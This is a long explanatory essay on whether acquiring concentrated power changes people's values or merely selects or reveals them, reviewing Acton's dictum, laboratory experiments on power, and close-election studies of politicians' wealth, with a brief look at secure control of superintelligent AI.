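# How acquiring concentrated power changes the values of those who hold it

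## What it would mean for power to change a person's values

The claim that power corrupts means that people who gain control over others come to behave worse than they did before. The best-known wording comes from Lord Acton, a Catholic historian and Liberal peer, who wrote in a letter of 5 April 1887 that "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely." Psychologists have since tested versions of the claim in laboratories, and economists and political scientists have looked for evidence of it among officeholders. More recently, people who study advanced AI have asked whether it would hold for someone whose power nobody could take away.

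Acton was arguing about how historians should judge the powerful, not proposing a theory of psychology. He had harshly reviewed a history of the papacy by Mandell Creighton, an Anglican clergyman, in the journal Creighton edited. Creighton printed the review but complained in private, according to First Things' *Power and corruption*, and a quarrel followed. Creighton thought that people in high office deserved some allowance. Acton, in the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*, refused to judge "Pope and King unlike other men" and held that any presumption should be against the powerful, and should be stronger the more power they had. He argued that historians had to hold these people responsible because the law had not. He would hang Elizabeth I if she had asked a gaoler to murder Mary Stuart, and William III if he had ordered the destruction of a Scottish clan.

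Straight after the famous sentence comes another: "Great men are almost always bad men", even when they have only influence and no authority. The economist David Henderson, writing for Econlib (2013), singled out this line and connected it with a chapter by Friedrich Hayek called "Why the Worst Get on Top". Acton then adds corruption by authority on top of the badness that he already expects. So his paragraph seems to contain two separate claims. One is a selection effect: power-holders differ from other people because of who seeks and wins power. The other is a causal effect of power, the difference that holding power makes to the same person. (Acton may also have thought that influence spoils people in its own way, in which case the line about great men is partly causal too.)

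The difference matters for blame, which was Acton's real subject. The historian Herbert Butterfield, in a text carried by the electronic library Eliohs, noticed that Acton's thesis could excuse a historical figure as easily as condemn him. If office spoils nearly everyone who enters it, a bad pope is partly a victim of the papacy. Creighton's reply to Acton was roughly similar. He said the men he wrote about were men like himself, tempted by power and constrained by their position as representatives of an institution. Some of them, he said, had made an intellectual mistake without necessarily committing a moral crime. All of these excuses could hold even if power had not changed what the popes wanted.

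### Power, values and preferences that point at their holder

*Power, Approach, and Inhibition* (Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson, 2003) defines power as a person's relative capacity to modify the states of others by providing or withholding resources or administering punishments. A manager who decides on bonuses has power in this sense, but it is limited because her staff can quit and the board can replace her. Power is concentrated when one person or a small group controls outcomes for many people who have little means of resisting or removing those in control. A dictator whose police answer to nobody else, for example, has concentrated power.

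A person's values are what they want for its own sake, as distinct from their beliefs, incentives and conduct. An observer sees only the conduct. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and Harvey Lederman give the example of Ahmed, who wants to catch a 7pm train and wrongly believes that he must leave home at six to do so. He therefore prefers leaving at six to leaving at half past, although he would otherwise rather stay home longer. If his belief were corrected, he would lose that preference but still want to catch the train. Presumably he wants to catch it for the sake of something else, such as an evening with his daughter, and tracing his reasons back eventually leads to something he wants for its own sake. His values change only if what he wants for its own sake changes.

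Anyone who says that power corrupts a person's values assumes that people have ultimate aims besides their own welfare, which power might weaken. Psychological egoism is the view that they don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) defines it as the view that each person has only one ultimate aim, their own welfare. If that were true, this inquiry would have little point, because power could not make anyone's ultimate aims more selfish. It could only give people better means of pursuing their welfare, or a different idea of what their welfare consists of.

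An indexical preference is a preference that refers to its holder. Two brothers who each want "that I inherit the farm" have the same preference in one sense, yet they want different things. If instead both want the farm to go to whoever will run it best, their preference is impartial: it gives its holder no special place, and the brothers can quarrel only about the facts. Philosophers draw almost the same line between agent-relative and agent-neutral reasons. Philip Pettit, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* quotes, counts a reason as agent-relative when nobody can state it in full without a pronoun that points back to the person who has it. Thomas Nagel had earlier offered a more formal test. Write the reason as a general rule, with the letter *p* for the person:

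- If an act will make someone happy, *p* has reason to promote it.
- If an act will make *p*'s friend happy, *p* has reason to promote it.

The upper rule is neutral, and the lower one is relative, or indexical, because *p* appears in its condition as well as its conclusion. By this test, a father's wish that his own children prosper is indexical, although few people would call it selfish. Even two perfect copies of one egoist would each favour themselves over the other, as a comment under Wei Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* points out.

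Much corruption may be a shift from impartial preferences towards indexical ones, but rulers can also govern badly without being selfish. The popes who built the Inquisition, Acton's main example, may have sincerely wanted to save souls, and Creighton thought that a clear and definite ideal of society was itself dangerous to the people who held one.

### Five explanations of the same sight

Acton's sentence describes a pattern without giving its cause. Even an admirer, in Edge's *Power Tends To Corrupt, And Absolute Power Corrupts Absolutely*, concedes that it is not quite an explanation. Suppose a politician lived modestly and published her accounts while in opposition, but three years after becoming a provincial governor she gives road contracts to friends and jails journalists. At least five things could explain this change in her behavior, and several could apply at once.

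Her values may have changed, so that she now cares less about honest government, which she once wanted for its own sake, or cares more about comfort and being obeyed. If she did not choose the change, it is value drift. If her values did change, we would expect her new conduct to outlast the circumstances that produced it. She would go on favouring friends even where she gained nothing by it and knew the facts, and some of the habit would survive her departure from office. We would also expect evidence from her earlier life, including the parts she never meant anyone to see, to show that she had different aims then.

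Another possibility is that power didn't change the governor, and that worse people are more likely to win it. On this account, a closer look at her early career would have turned up the same dishonesty, and her conduct is shocking only because we compare her with ordinary citizens instead of other people who fight their way into governorships. According to MPR News' *Why power entices the wrong kind of people* (2022), the political scientist Brian Klaas built his book *Corruptible* around the choice between this explanation and the previous one, asking whether power corrupts good people or bad people take power. The useful comparison is between candidates who won and similar candidates who lost. If selection fully explains the behavior, the losers are just as bad. Heirs to a throne are also useful to study because they gain power through birth rather than ambition, though a reader of Henderson's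 piece objected that murder and rebellion decided many successions.

Robert Caro, the biographer of Lyndon Johnson and of the New York planner Robert Moses, has a different view. He no longer believes that power always corrupts. He told Diane Coutu, in the interview *Robert Caro*, that power always reveals a leader, because once he doesn't need anybody any more, we see how he always wanted to treat people. In the prologue to *The Passage of Power*, quoted in The Millions' *America's Jug-Eared Achilles*, Caro argues that a man who is trying to persuade others to give him power has to conceal what he is like, and that this need fades as his power grows. During his rise in Congress, for example, Johnson attached himself to two lonely and powerful bachelors there, Richard Russell and Sam Rayburn, and treated each as a father. On Sundays he had one to brunch and the other to dinner, so that neither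 would see how he behaved with the other.

Revelation differs from selection because the governor's conduct changes when she takes office, and from value change because her aims stay the same. The aims that power reveals can be good. When Johnson was president, his advisers told him not to spend his power on lost causes, and he asked what the presidency was for, in a scene that the Los Angeles Times' *Book review* (2012) retells. His commitment to civil rights followed. According to the reviewer, ambition had previously trumped his compassion for the poor, which suggests that he had always wanted both to advance himself and to help the poor, and that these aims conflicted less once he had won the presidency. Truthdig's *Robert Caro, LBJ and the Pursuit of Power* (2026) reports that Caro has also said that "Power can cleanse". This is a stronger claim than that power reveals, and the two are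 hard to reconcile, because if power cleansed Johnson, it changed him.

Caro's view is very hard to refute from conduct in office alone, because a biographer can read anything a leader does with power back into what he always wanted, whether that is Johnson's civil rights laws or his war in Vietnam. Testing the idea requires evidence from before the leader gained power. Acton advised historians to work from letters, and thought that no public figure had ever survived the publication of their private correspondence. If the governor's old letters are full of contempt for journalists, power revealed what she already valued. If they show real respect for a free press, and she wrote them to people she had no reason to impress, something in her has changed. Laboratory evidence doesn't help much with this. Keltner and colleagues associate elevated power with disinhibited behaviour, which is what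 one would expect if power released old wants, but it could equally be how new ones begin.

The governor's incentives may have changed instead. She wants what she always wanted, but her party's survival now depends on contractors who expect a return, and a hostile newspaper could end her career. Creighton at first explained Pope Sixtus IV's approval of the Spanish Inquisition similarly, as a matter of official routine that Sixtus could have refused only by announcing a new principle. This explanation can be tested by changing the incentives while the same person stays in office. If an independent auditor arrives, or her seat becomes safe, her conduct should improve quickly, even where the auditor cannot see, because she never wanted to do these things for their own sake. If power had only revealed values she already had, she would behave well where the auditor could see and carry on as before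 elsewhere. When a successor of quite different character ends up doing the same things, the position is probably responsible.

Finally, her information may have got worse. Perhaps she jails journalists because her security chief has told her that they are plotting a coup. People who depend on her have reason to tell her what she wants to hear, and the more people depend on her, the fewer will correct her. Like Ahmed, she acts on a false belief, but her mistake harms other people. If this is what went wrong, an accurate report from somebody with nothing to gain should change what she does. Sometimes ignorance is not a valid excuse. Creighton pleaded that the men of the past "knew not what they did", but in the same letter he wrote of Sixtus, "I think he knew better", conceding the point to Acton.

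### Why a headcount cannot separate selection from corruption

Comparing the share of powerful people who behave badly with the share in the general population cannot establish that power caused the difference, as a small calculation shows.

Suppose that in a population of 10,000 people, 1,000 are bad and 9,000 are decent. If 5% of the bad people and 1% of the decent people reach power, 50 bad people and 90 decent ones hold it. Bad people then make up about 36% of the powerful, compared with 10% of the population, even though power has not changed anyone's values. If power then makes a tenth of the decent people who hold it bad, nine more people are bad, and the share rises to 59 out of 140, or about 42%.

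An observer who sees only the 42% cannot recover this history. Selection alone would give the same figure if bad people were about 6.6 times as likely to reach power instead of five. In general, if *b* is the share of bad people in the population, *r* is how many times likelier they are to reach power, and *c* is the share of decent power-holders whom power then spoils, the share of bad people among the powerful is

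(*br* + *c*(1 − *b*)) / (*br* + 1 − *b*).

Even if *b* is known, one observed number is not enough to determine both *r* and *c*, and *r* is known nowhere near precisely enough to distinguish 5 from 6.6.

Following the same people over time would help distinguish selection from change. In the mixed case, 36% of them are bad when they take office and 42% are bad later, whereas under pure selection 42% are bad throughout. That gap is only nine people out of 140, which is easy to miss. Studies that assign power at random give a cleaner contrast. Only 10% of people chosen by lottery would be bad at the start. If power then made a tenth of the others bad, the total would rise to 19%, whereas it would stay at 10% if power changed no one.

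Even a perfect lottery would leave most of the question unanswered. It would isolate the causal effect of power, but four of the five explanations are causal, and the lottery could not distinguish between them. A winner who starts to behave badly may have new values, may no longer need to hide old ones, may face new pressures, or may be surrounded by flatterers. "Spoiled" in the calculation covers all four possibilities.

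### Whether a decent person should seek power

Which explanation is right also affects what a well-meaning person should do. Ajeya Cotra, who works on risks from AI, argues in *Does power corrupt?* that the two explanations lead to nearly opposite advice. A good person should avoid power if it corrupts people, but should seek it if bad people merely tend to win it, to make up for them. Cotra suspects that the second pattern, selection, is more robust. Her example is Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire convicted of fraud in 2023, who she thinks was the same man before he had his billions and after he lost them.

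Cotra does accept that power could lead a decent person astray. People who want favours will distort what the powerful hear, a comfortable life is hard to give up, and getting and keeping power may require harmful acts that its holder never makes up for. Flattery distorts the holder's information, and the harmful acts are a response to incentives. Only the growing attachment to comfort comes close to a change in values. Cotra also observes that people such as Martin Luther King and Nelson Mandela probably tried to gain power to do more good, and that many who did so turned out fine. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a list of famously good people leaves out anyone whom power ruined on the way.

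A reader of her essay replied that selection, like corruption, can be a reason not to seek power, because people do not know whether they are the kind who would misuse it. Suppose I think there is a 10% chance that I would use power for evil. If evil people are much more likely to succeed, the chance might be 30–50% in the cases where I actually get power, so the reader concluded that one should not try. Those figures imply that bad people are between about four and nine times as likely as good people to reach power, a range that includes the ratio of five in the calculation above.

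The reply works against complacency, but its conclusion doesn't quite follow. If I don't take the post, somebody else usually will, and that person has come through the same filter. On these numbers, my seeking power makes little difference either way, unless I have evidence about myself beyond the base rate. The advice to avoid power because it corrupts has a similar problem, since refusing a post only means that it corrupts someone else instead. That advice is better suited to power that doesn't need to exist at all.

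Other people can't easily check either. *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* argues that outsiders have trouble knowing how far to trust stated motives, particularly when acting on them leads to the same outcomes as self-interested power-seeking. Another of Cotra's readers described politicians who privately thought their leader unfit for office but kept quiet to preserve their influence for a more important moment, which for most of them never came. They may have wanted the right thing throughout, but a person who always postpones using power well is hard to distinguish from one who no longer wants to, perhaps even for that person.

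The evidence on what power does to people comes from those who could still lose it and who would in any case grow old and die. It doesn't settle what would happen to someone with secure control of a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task, or to an upload, a person's mind run as software that can be copied, paused and edited. Rose Hadshar, in a podcast episode that Zershaaneh Qureshi presents, doubts that checks and balances that evolved over centuries at human speed will carry over to vast workforces of AI systems. Seth Herd, in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026), expects secure power to make most people better. What would happen depends largely on which of the five explanations accounts for how powerful people have behaved so far. Security and an honest adviser might rid a ruler of fear and false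 beliefs, but they would not affect who wins power, and they would leave the ruler free to act on whatever he wanted all along.

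## Experiments that give people power at random

Psychologists can remove the selection effect by assigning power at random. Apart from chance differences, the people who get power are then no more ambitious or dishonest than the people who don't, so any difference in how the two groups behave comes from power itself.

Experimenters usually give people power in one of three ways. Some let one participant decide what another will be paid. Others assign a role, such as manager or professor, which may carry little real control. The easiest method is to ask people to recall a time when they had power over somebody, or when somebody had power over them, and then observe their behavior. *From Power to Action* (Galinsky, Gruenfeld and Magee, 2003) is the usual source for this method. Recalling power at most brings back the feeling of having it, so the results matter here only if that feeling affects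 people the way actual power does.

### Supervisors with and without control of pay

The psychologist David Kipnis published an early experiment, "Does Power Corrupt?", in 1972. *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (MacLellan, 2013) describes how 28 business students supervised workers at a distance on a simulated task. Half the supervisors could give raises, make deductions or transfer workers, and the rest had to rely on persuasion. Those with formal powers made 198 attempts to influence their workers and used persuasion in 32 of them, or 16%. The others used persuasion every time because they had no other option, so this comparison shows little more than that people use the means of influence available to them.

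Supervisors with formal powers rated their workers lower than those without, and the more often they had tried to influence a worker, the less they valued that worker. There were 14 supervisors in each group. Five of those with powers (35%) wanted to meet the worker over a coffee or a coke, compared with eleven of those without (79%). Chance alone would produce a gap that large in about one in twenty such experiments, so the result is suggestive at best.

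Even if the gap is real, it may reflect a change in beliefs rather than values. Supervisors without powers were almost three times as likely to say that the workers' effort came from the workers' own motivation, while supervisors with powers more often attributed it to something external, such as pay. That is a reasonable inference for someone who has just been handing out raises. A supervisor who thinks a worker tries only for the money may well think less of that worker without caring any less about people in general. Kipnis also found no difference in self-esteem between the groups, which is weak evidence against the idea that power had inflated the supervisors' opinions of themselves.

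MacLellan looked for a published replication, but none of the specialists he wrote to knew of one. He then ran a pilot, in which hardly anybody used formal power in either condition. It covered only 28 influence attempts, so it is weak evidence about whether managers have changed since 1972. He also worried about the sample, because an earlier study had found that MBA students scored higher than working managers on a test of Machiavellianism, the tendency to manipulate other people. Assigning business students to the two groups by lot makes the groups comparable, but the results still may not apply to other people.

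### Leaders who divide money

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues gave people real control over other people's earnings. They recruited 478 students from business classes at a Swiss university and chose 162 of them at random as leaders. By default, a leader earned 220 points and each follower earned 190. The researchers later paid out the points in cash. A leader with one follower could instead give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or take 50 more points while the follower lost 60. Some leaders also had a fourth option, which gained them 150 points while the follower lost 180. Other leaders had three followers, who shared the loss from any selfish choice. Selfish choices always reduced total earnings, because followers lost six points for every five that the leader gained.

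*Does power corrupt the mind?*, by Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues, later used the same payment scheme with students at another European university and analysed 149 leaders. The table gives the share of leaders who made a selfish choice. Bendahan and colleagues' figures are predictions from their statistical model, while Giurge and colleagues' figures come from a simple count of the choices.

| Leader's power | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
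|---|---|---|
| One follower, three options | 39% | 24% |
| Three followers, three options | 61% | 26% |
| One follower, four options | 59% | 53% |
| Three followers, four options | 78% | 47% |

Giving leaders an extra selfish option led to more selfish choices in both experiments, but giving them more followers did so only in the first. The effect of the extra option is also less certain than the table suggests. Giurge and colleagues had excluded a dozen or so leaders whose sessions were too small to guarantee anonymity, and the effect was no longer statistically significant when these leaders were added back. They suggest that leaders may have chosen less selfishly when they could tell who their followers were.

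If both effects are real, leaders with more power act more selfishly, but they may not want anything different. With three followers, the selfish option takes 20 points from each, while with one follower it takes 60 from that person. Bendahan and colleagues concede that leaders may have thought they were doing less harm to each individual.

This could change a leader's choice even if her values stay the same. Suppose she cares about her own points but dislikes earning more than her followers, and counts each point of the gap as a loss of half a point to herself. With one follower, the selfish option gives her 270 points and the follower 130. The gap is 140, so the option is worth 270 − 70 = 200 to her, and she chooses an even split, which gives each of them 210. With three followers, the selfish option leaves each of them with 170. The gap is now 100 and the option is worth 270 − 50 = 220,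 so she chooses it.

Something similar applies to the fourth option. Bendahan and colleagues write a leader's satisfaction as

*U* = *L* + *lx* − *c*(*p*) × max(*x* − *n*, 0),

where *L* is what the leader starts with, *x* is how far she goes in taking from the followers, *l* is what she gains for each unit of *x*, and *n* is the most that the social norm allows. The term *c*(*p*) is the psychological cost of each unit beyond the norm, and they assume that it falls as power *p* rises. If *c* measures how much a leader minds wronging people, then a fall in *c* could be a change in values. But the cost of breaking a norm may instead be a lump sum. A leader who would need 100 points to break her word at all will refuse 50 and accept 150. She had that price before anyone gave her power, and the fourth option was merely the first offer to meet it.

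A second experiment tested whether leaders would break a standard they had endorsed. Before participants knew their roles, the researchers asked them what a responsible leader should choose. About 81% picked the default, 16% the even split and 3% the selfish option, and the researchers announced the result to everyone. The 168 leaders then made fifteen decisions in three blocks of five. The game stayed the same for 96 of them, while the other 72 gained two more followers after the first block and the very selfish fourth option after the second. Among leaders who had not endorsed selfishness, 47% of those with constant power avoided it throughout the last two blocks, compared with 19% of those whose power grew.

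That comparison probably exaggerates the effect somewhat, because the leaders whose power would later grow were already a little more selfish in the first block, though chance could explain the difference. The trend within each group is better evidence. As power grew, the predicted chance that a leader would choose selfishly in all five rounds of a block rose from 20% to 25% and then to 39%. Most of the increase came with the fourth option, when there was more to gain.

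Where power stayed constant, the same figure was 14%, 13% and 15%. For fifteen rounds, these leaders had complete control over what another person earned, and their behavior didn't get worse. If exercising power alone reduced concern for others, we might expect to see some decline here, though one laboratory session is very short.

Before the game, Bendahan and colleagues polled participants on what a responsible leader should do. The experiment therefore shows people acting against a standard they had stated, but they may still have believed in it while they took the money. The data don't quite support the paper's conclusion that even honest people "rather easily changed their moral perspectives" after a taste of power.

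The design rules out some explanations for bad conduct in office. The researchers chose leaders by lot, so selection can't explain the difference between the groups. They told leaders exactly what each choice would do, and followers had no say and no chance to flatter them, so bad information can't explain it either. The difference could still come from a change in values, the release of desires people already had, or a response to larger rewards.

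### Whether power changes moral reasoning

Giurge and colleagues came closer to measuring values. They gave leaders a short version of the Defining Issues Test after the leaders had learned how many followers and payout options they had, but before they divided the money. People taking the test read moral dilemmas, such as whether a doctor should give an overdose of painkillers to a patient in pain, and say which considerations matter most to their decision. The score is the percentage of weight a person gives to principles of justice and the common good. The average score was 39, and leaders with three followers scored 6.6 points lower than leaders with one, a difference of about half a standard deviation. The number of payout options made no clear difference.

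None of the dilemmas involved the game or the leader's own pay. If power over strangers' earnings changes what a person thinks is important in a hospital, the effect extends beyond the game, as we would expect if the person's values had changed.

I wouldn't lean on the result too heavily, however, and neither do Giurge and colleagues on all of it.

The researchers excluded 28 leaders, including some who had given unreliable or inconsistent answers on the test, which leaders took after learning how much power they had. Dropping people for something they did after the draw weakens the protection the draw provides. A lower score also doesn't necessarily mean more selfishness. In the theory behind the test, people below the level of principle may be following self-interest, the law, or the expectations of people close to them.

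The same leaders' choices about money also fit poorly with the idea that power changed their values. Leaders with three followers reasoned in a less principled way, yet they were no more selfish when they divided the points. Giurge and colleagues did find an indirect path linking more followers to weaker moral reasoning, and weaker reasoning to more selfish payouts, but only in a model they fitted after an earlier one had failed. The path was no longer significant when they controlled for age, gender and education. They call this evidence suggestive, which seems about right.

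### Approach, inhibition and attention

The most influential account of why power changes conduct is the approach/inhibition theory, which Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson set out in 2003. It runs as follows:

1. Power brings rewards, such as money, comfort and praise, and leaves fewer people able to punish or interfere. Lack of power brings more threats and constraints.
2. Reward and freedom activate an approach system, the part of human psychology that pursues what a person wants. Threat and punishment activate an inhibition system, which makes a person watchful and slow to act.
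3. People with power therefore feel better, notice opportunities more than dangers, judge others quickly and act with less restraint. People without it are more anxious, think more carefully and fit their conduct to the situation.
4. Powerful people come to see others more in terms of their own goals, and do things that fear or embarrassment would once have stopped.

None of these steps requires a person to want anything new. An official who kept his temper because his superiors were watching may lose it more often after a promotion, even though he is no angrier than before.

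In three experiments, Galinsky and colleagues found that power made people more likely to act. People given power in a group task were more likely to take another card in a simulated game of blackjack, and people who had recalled having power were more likely to do something about an annoying electric fan in the room. Recalling power also made people more likely to act in a social dilemma, where private and common interests conflict, whether acting helped or harmed the group. This looks much more like a readiness to act than an increase in selfishness.

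The theory also concerns attention to other people. In an experiment that Galinsky, Magee, Inesi and Gruenfeld published in 2006, people recalled having or lacking power and then drew a capital E on their own foreheads. Those who had recalled having power more often drew it so that it read correctly from their own side and backwards to anyone facing them. If they failed to imagine how the letter looked to someone else, that was a lapse of attention, which can happen without a person caring any less about others. The result has not held up well. Many Labs 3, a 2016 project in which about twenty research groups repeated a set of published experiments, found essentially no effect.

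Other evidence points the opposite way. MacLellan describes an experiment by Overbeck and Park (2001) in which people played professors or students and exchanged emails about a meeting. Those who played professors later remembered more of the details. Perhaps having power made them feel responsible for the students.

### Whether power acts on traits people already have

Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh argued in 2001 that the effect of power depends on what a person associates with it. They used a questionnaire to identify people with a communal orientation, who associate power with responsibility for others, and people with an exchange orientation, who see it as a means to their own ends. Each participant then divided work between themselves and absent people. According to MacLellan's summary, exchange-oriented participants gave more work to the others, while communal participants took more themselves.

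DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012), in *Does power corrupt or enable?*, found a similar pattern with moral identity, which is roughly how central being a moral person is to someone's self-image. In a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, feeling powerful was associated with more self-interest among people with a weak moral identity and less among those with a strong one. This is close to Robert Caro's view that power reveals. It also fits the approach/inhibition theory, which is usually contrasted with Caro's view, because people who act with less restraint will act more on their own dispositions, including good ones.

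If power only releases existing traits, it should make generous people more generous and selfish people more selfish, whereas if it corrupts, it should make most people more selfish. Bendahan and colleagues had measured their leaders' honesty with a personality questionnaire some weeks beforehand. Honest leaders started out less selfish, but their selfishness grew with power about as much as anyone else's. How selfishly leaders had played an earlier game made no clear difference to this growth either. This seems to support the view that power corrupts, although 168 leaders is a small sample for detecting such differences.

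Power's effect on the growth of selfish choices did depend on testosterone, and was more than twice as large among leaders with high levels as among those with low levels. Since the researchers measured testosterone and did not assign it, something else that goes with it could be responsible. The same caution applies to moral identity, communal orientation and conscientiousness, which cannot be assigned at random as power can.

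The game also has a flaw as a test between these readings. Extra power came with a very selfish option but never a very generous one, so a leader who wanted to do a great deal of good could give up at most 10 points. The counts that Giurge and colleagues report offer a small hint that this limit might hide a wish to do good. With three options, 38% of leaders with one follower chose the even split, compared with 50% of leaders with three followers. With four options, the figures were 30% and 37%. These groups are small, and the even split also achieved more with three followers, since the same sacrifice helped three people. Still, we would expect this pattern if some leaders wanted to do good and power let them do more of it.

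Findings on moral judgement also conflict. *Power and moral thinking* (2019), a review, argues that feeling powerful amplifies moral thinking rather than corrupting it, making people deliberate more and hold more firmly to principles. Zheng and Guinote (2022), in *How power affects moral judgments*, also link power to rule-based judgements, but they attribute this to powerful people relying more on intuition. Giurge and colleagues, by contrast, found less principled reasoning. Some of this disagreement must come from differences in what the studies measure, because a person can follow a rule firmly without having thought about justice.

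Power does not increase every temptation. Giurge and colleagues cite an experiment in which power made people more willing to behave unethically when they themselves would benefit, but less willing when someone else would. *Powerlessness Also Corrupts* (2022) reports that people with less power tell more lies to promote themselves. They presumably have more need to promote themselves.

### How far the laboratory results can be trusted

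Many experiments on power have a problem with demand effects, where participants guess what the researcher expects and act accordingly. Someone who has just written about bossing a colleague around, and then has to divide some money, may well see the connection. Sturm and Antonakis make this criticism of much of the field in their review *Interpersonal Power*. The games of Bendahan and colleagues are less prone to this problem, because each leader in the first experiment saw only one version and didn't know that others had more or less power.

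Foulk, a management researcher, and his colleagues studied people at their jobs rather than in a laboratory. They compared days on which they had made participants feel powerful with control days. On power days, participants reported behaving more abusively towards their co-workers and experiencing more rudeness from others. Both findings rely on self-reports, so it is hard to know how much behaviour changed and how much participants had become readier to notice or admit it.

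The best-known failure in this area is power posing. In 2010 Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap reported that holding an expansive posture for a couple of minutes changed people's hormones and made them more willing to gamble. In a larger experiment in 2015, Eva Ranehill and colleagues found no change in hormones or gambling, although people said they felt more powerful. Carney later said she no longer believed in the effect. The failure matters beyond research on posture because it shows that people can report feeling powerful without behaving any differently.

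Fraud is also a concern, because Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist who admitted in 2011 that he had invented data, co-wrote several papers on power and morality. *Notes on the Psychology of Power*, posted on an online forum, advises readers to check or discard any paper connected with him, and warns more generally about small student samples. Giurge and colleagues still cite a 2009 paper by Lammers and Stapel on when powerful people judge by rules and when by outcomes. A journal may have good reason not to retract such a paper, for instance if a co-author collected the data, but its findings need independent replication before readers can rely on them much.

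### The prison studies

The Stanford prison experiment of 1971 is probably the most famous demonstration that power corrupts. Philip Zimbardo randomly assigned healthy students to be prisoners or guards in a makeshift prison in a university basement. As MacLellan retells it, the guards forced prisoners to do push-ups, restricted their use of the toilet and made them sleep on concrete, and Zimbardo stopped the experiment after six days instead of the planned fourteen. The usual reading is that being given power made ordinary young men cruel.

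The French researcher Thibault Le Texier examined the archive of the Stanford prison experiment and interviewed participants. In a 2019 article, he concluded that the experimenters had told the guards how to treat the prisoners and that the guards knew what results the experimenters wanted. He also found that the guards had reason to see themselves as assistants to the experiment rather than its subjects. If so, the guards were partly following instructions from people with authority over them. Zimbardo assigned the roles at random, but no group of guards had power without the instructions, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

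The BBC prison study, which Alex Haslam and Stephen Reicher ran for television in 2001, gave the guards less direction. The guards were uneasy about their position, never formed much of a group and hesitated to use their powers, while the prisoners grew more united and eventually overthrew them. The study shows that giving people a uniform and a set of keys is not enough to make them tyrannical within a few days. But it involved only fifteen men, who knew they would be seen on television, so it doesn't show that guards are usually gentle.

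### Minutes of power and lasting values

The best evidence that power can change more than a single choice may come from a study of narcissism. In the University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism*, researchers told each of 206 people that they had scored highest on tests of leadership. They then told half of them that they would be the boss of a group task, with control over subordinates and rewards, and the other half that they would share control equally. Because everyone had received the same praise, any difference between the groups came from the promise of power and not from success. The researchers concluded that power led to corruption by raising narcissism, which they measured with a standard personality questionnaire.

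Psychologists normally treat narcissism as a stable part of personality. If being named boss can shift people's narcissism scores within one session, either personality changes very quickly or the questionnaire partly records how people feel at that moment. The second seems more likely. The feeling of entitlement may disappear soon after the session, and it would count as a change in values only if it lasted.

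Bendahan and colleagues could easily have tested this by adding a block to the end of their game, which stopped after the block in which leaders had the most power. In the added block, leaders would have lost the extra followers and the fourth option. If they went straight back to their earlier choices, the larger rewards would explain most of their behavior. If they stayed more selfish than the leaders whose power had never grown, something in them would have changed, if only a habit. Testing them again a month later would have been even better.

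Even a longer experiment would estimate the effect of power on randomly chosen students, some of whom may never have wanted it. Kim and Guinote note that dominant people are more likely to become leaders, especially when groups compete. The effect on people who fight for power could be larger, or it could be smaller because they have less restraint to lose.

It is also unclear whether total power has the same effect as the power leaders had in these games, only stronger. Giurge and colleagues mention a 2008 experiment by Handgraaf and others in which people became more selfish as their power over another person grew, but the effect weakened when the other person was completely powerless. Perhaps people feel some responsibility for someone who can do nothing in reply. But the followers in Bendahan and colleagues' game were just as powerless, and many of their leaders still took the money.

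## Comparisons of people who won and lost office or wealth

Students in laboratory experiments hold power for an hour or so, usually without having asked for it, whereas politicians compete for it, keep it for years and can do serious damage with it. Offices aren't assigned at random, so economists and political scientists study elections that were almost ties, which are the closest thing to a lottery.

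Suppose a candidate for mayor wins with 50.2% of the vote. A rainstorm in the other half of town might have reversed the result. Over several hundred such races, the narrow winners and narrow losers should have been about equally ambitious, honest and rich on the eve of the election, so any difference that appears later comes from winning. Let *m* be a candidate's margin, which is negative for a loser, and let *E*[*Y* | *m*] be the average later outcome, such as wealth, among candidates with that margin. The effect of office is the jump at zero:

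lim(*m*→0⁺) *E*[*Y* | *m*] − lim(*m*→0⁻) *E*[*Y* | *m*].

Statisticians call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. Nearly all the winners and losers wanted power, so the design measures how office affects people who seek it. It doesn't show how those people compare with everyone else.

Lotteries allow a similar comparison for wealth, because chance decides who wins among people who bought the same tickets. Panel studies interview the same people year after year, so researchers can compare each person with their earlier self. This removes the effect of fixed differences between people, but not the effect of other changes around the time of a promotion, such as ageing or having children. Panel researchers therefore usually add a comparison group of people who were not promoted.

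### What office does to a politician's wealth

Candidates for state office in India have to disclose what they own. Fisman, Schulz and Vig (2014), in *The Private Returns to Public Office*, used these disclosures to compare winners with runners-up. The winners' assets grew 3–5 percent a year faster, and the gap also appeared in close elections. Over a five-year term, a gap of four points a year would leave the winner roughly a fifth richer than a runner-up who started with the same assets. The gap was wider in more corrupt states and among politicians who became ministers, which suggests that at least some of the money came from misusing office.

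In *The Private Gains from Political Office*, Bastos (2025) made a similar comparison between Brazilian mayors and runners-up, using data from more than 10,000 elections between 2008 and 2024. The average mayor gained little from office, as the wealth of both groups grew about 11–12% a year. But in municipalities with weak oversight and poor administration, mayors' wealth grew 7.5 to 10.5 percentage points a year faster than that of runners-up. If the runners-up there did about as well as those in the whole sample, such a mayor would end a four-year term between 30% and 43% richer than the rival. Mayors in towns without a local radio news station also gained from office, while those in well-monitored towns gained nothing or even lost by it.

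Mayors in towns with and without a radio station looked much alike on the characteristics Bastos could observe, so the difference probably doesn't come from worse people winning where oversight is weak. It seems to come from what mayors can get away with. If holding office made people greedier, we would expect it to do so in towns with a radio station too. It may have done so, with the station keeping mayors from acting on their greed, but we can't tell from wealth data alone.

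Both studies may also miss losers who give up politics, because candidates file a declaration when they stand for election and these losers may never file another. Even if chance nearly decides who wins a close election, the winners and losers who run again may not be comparable. Politicians may also hide what they steal, which would make the true gap larger.

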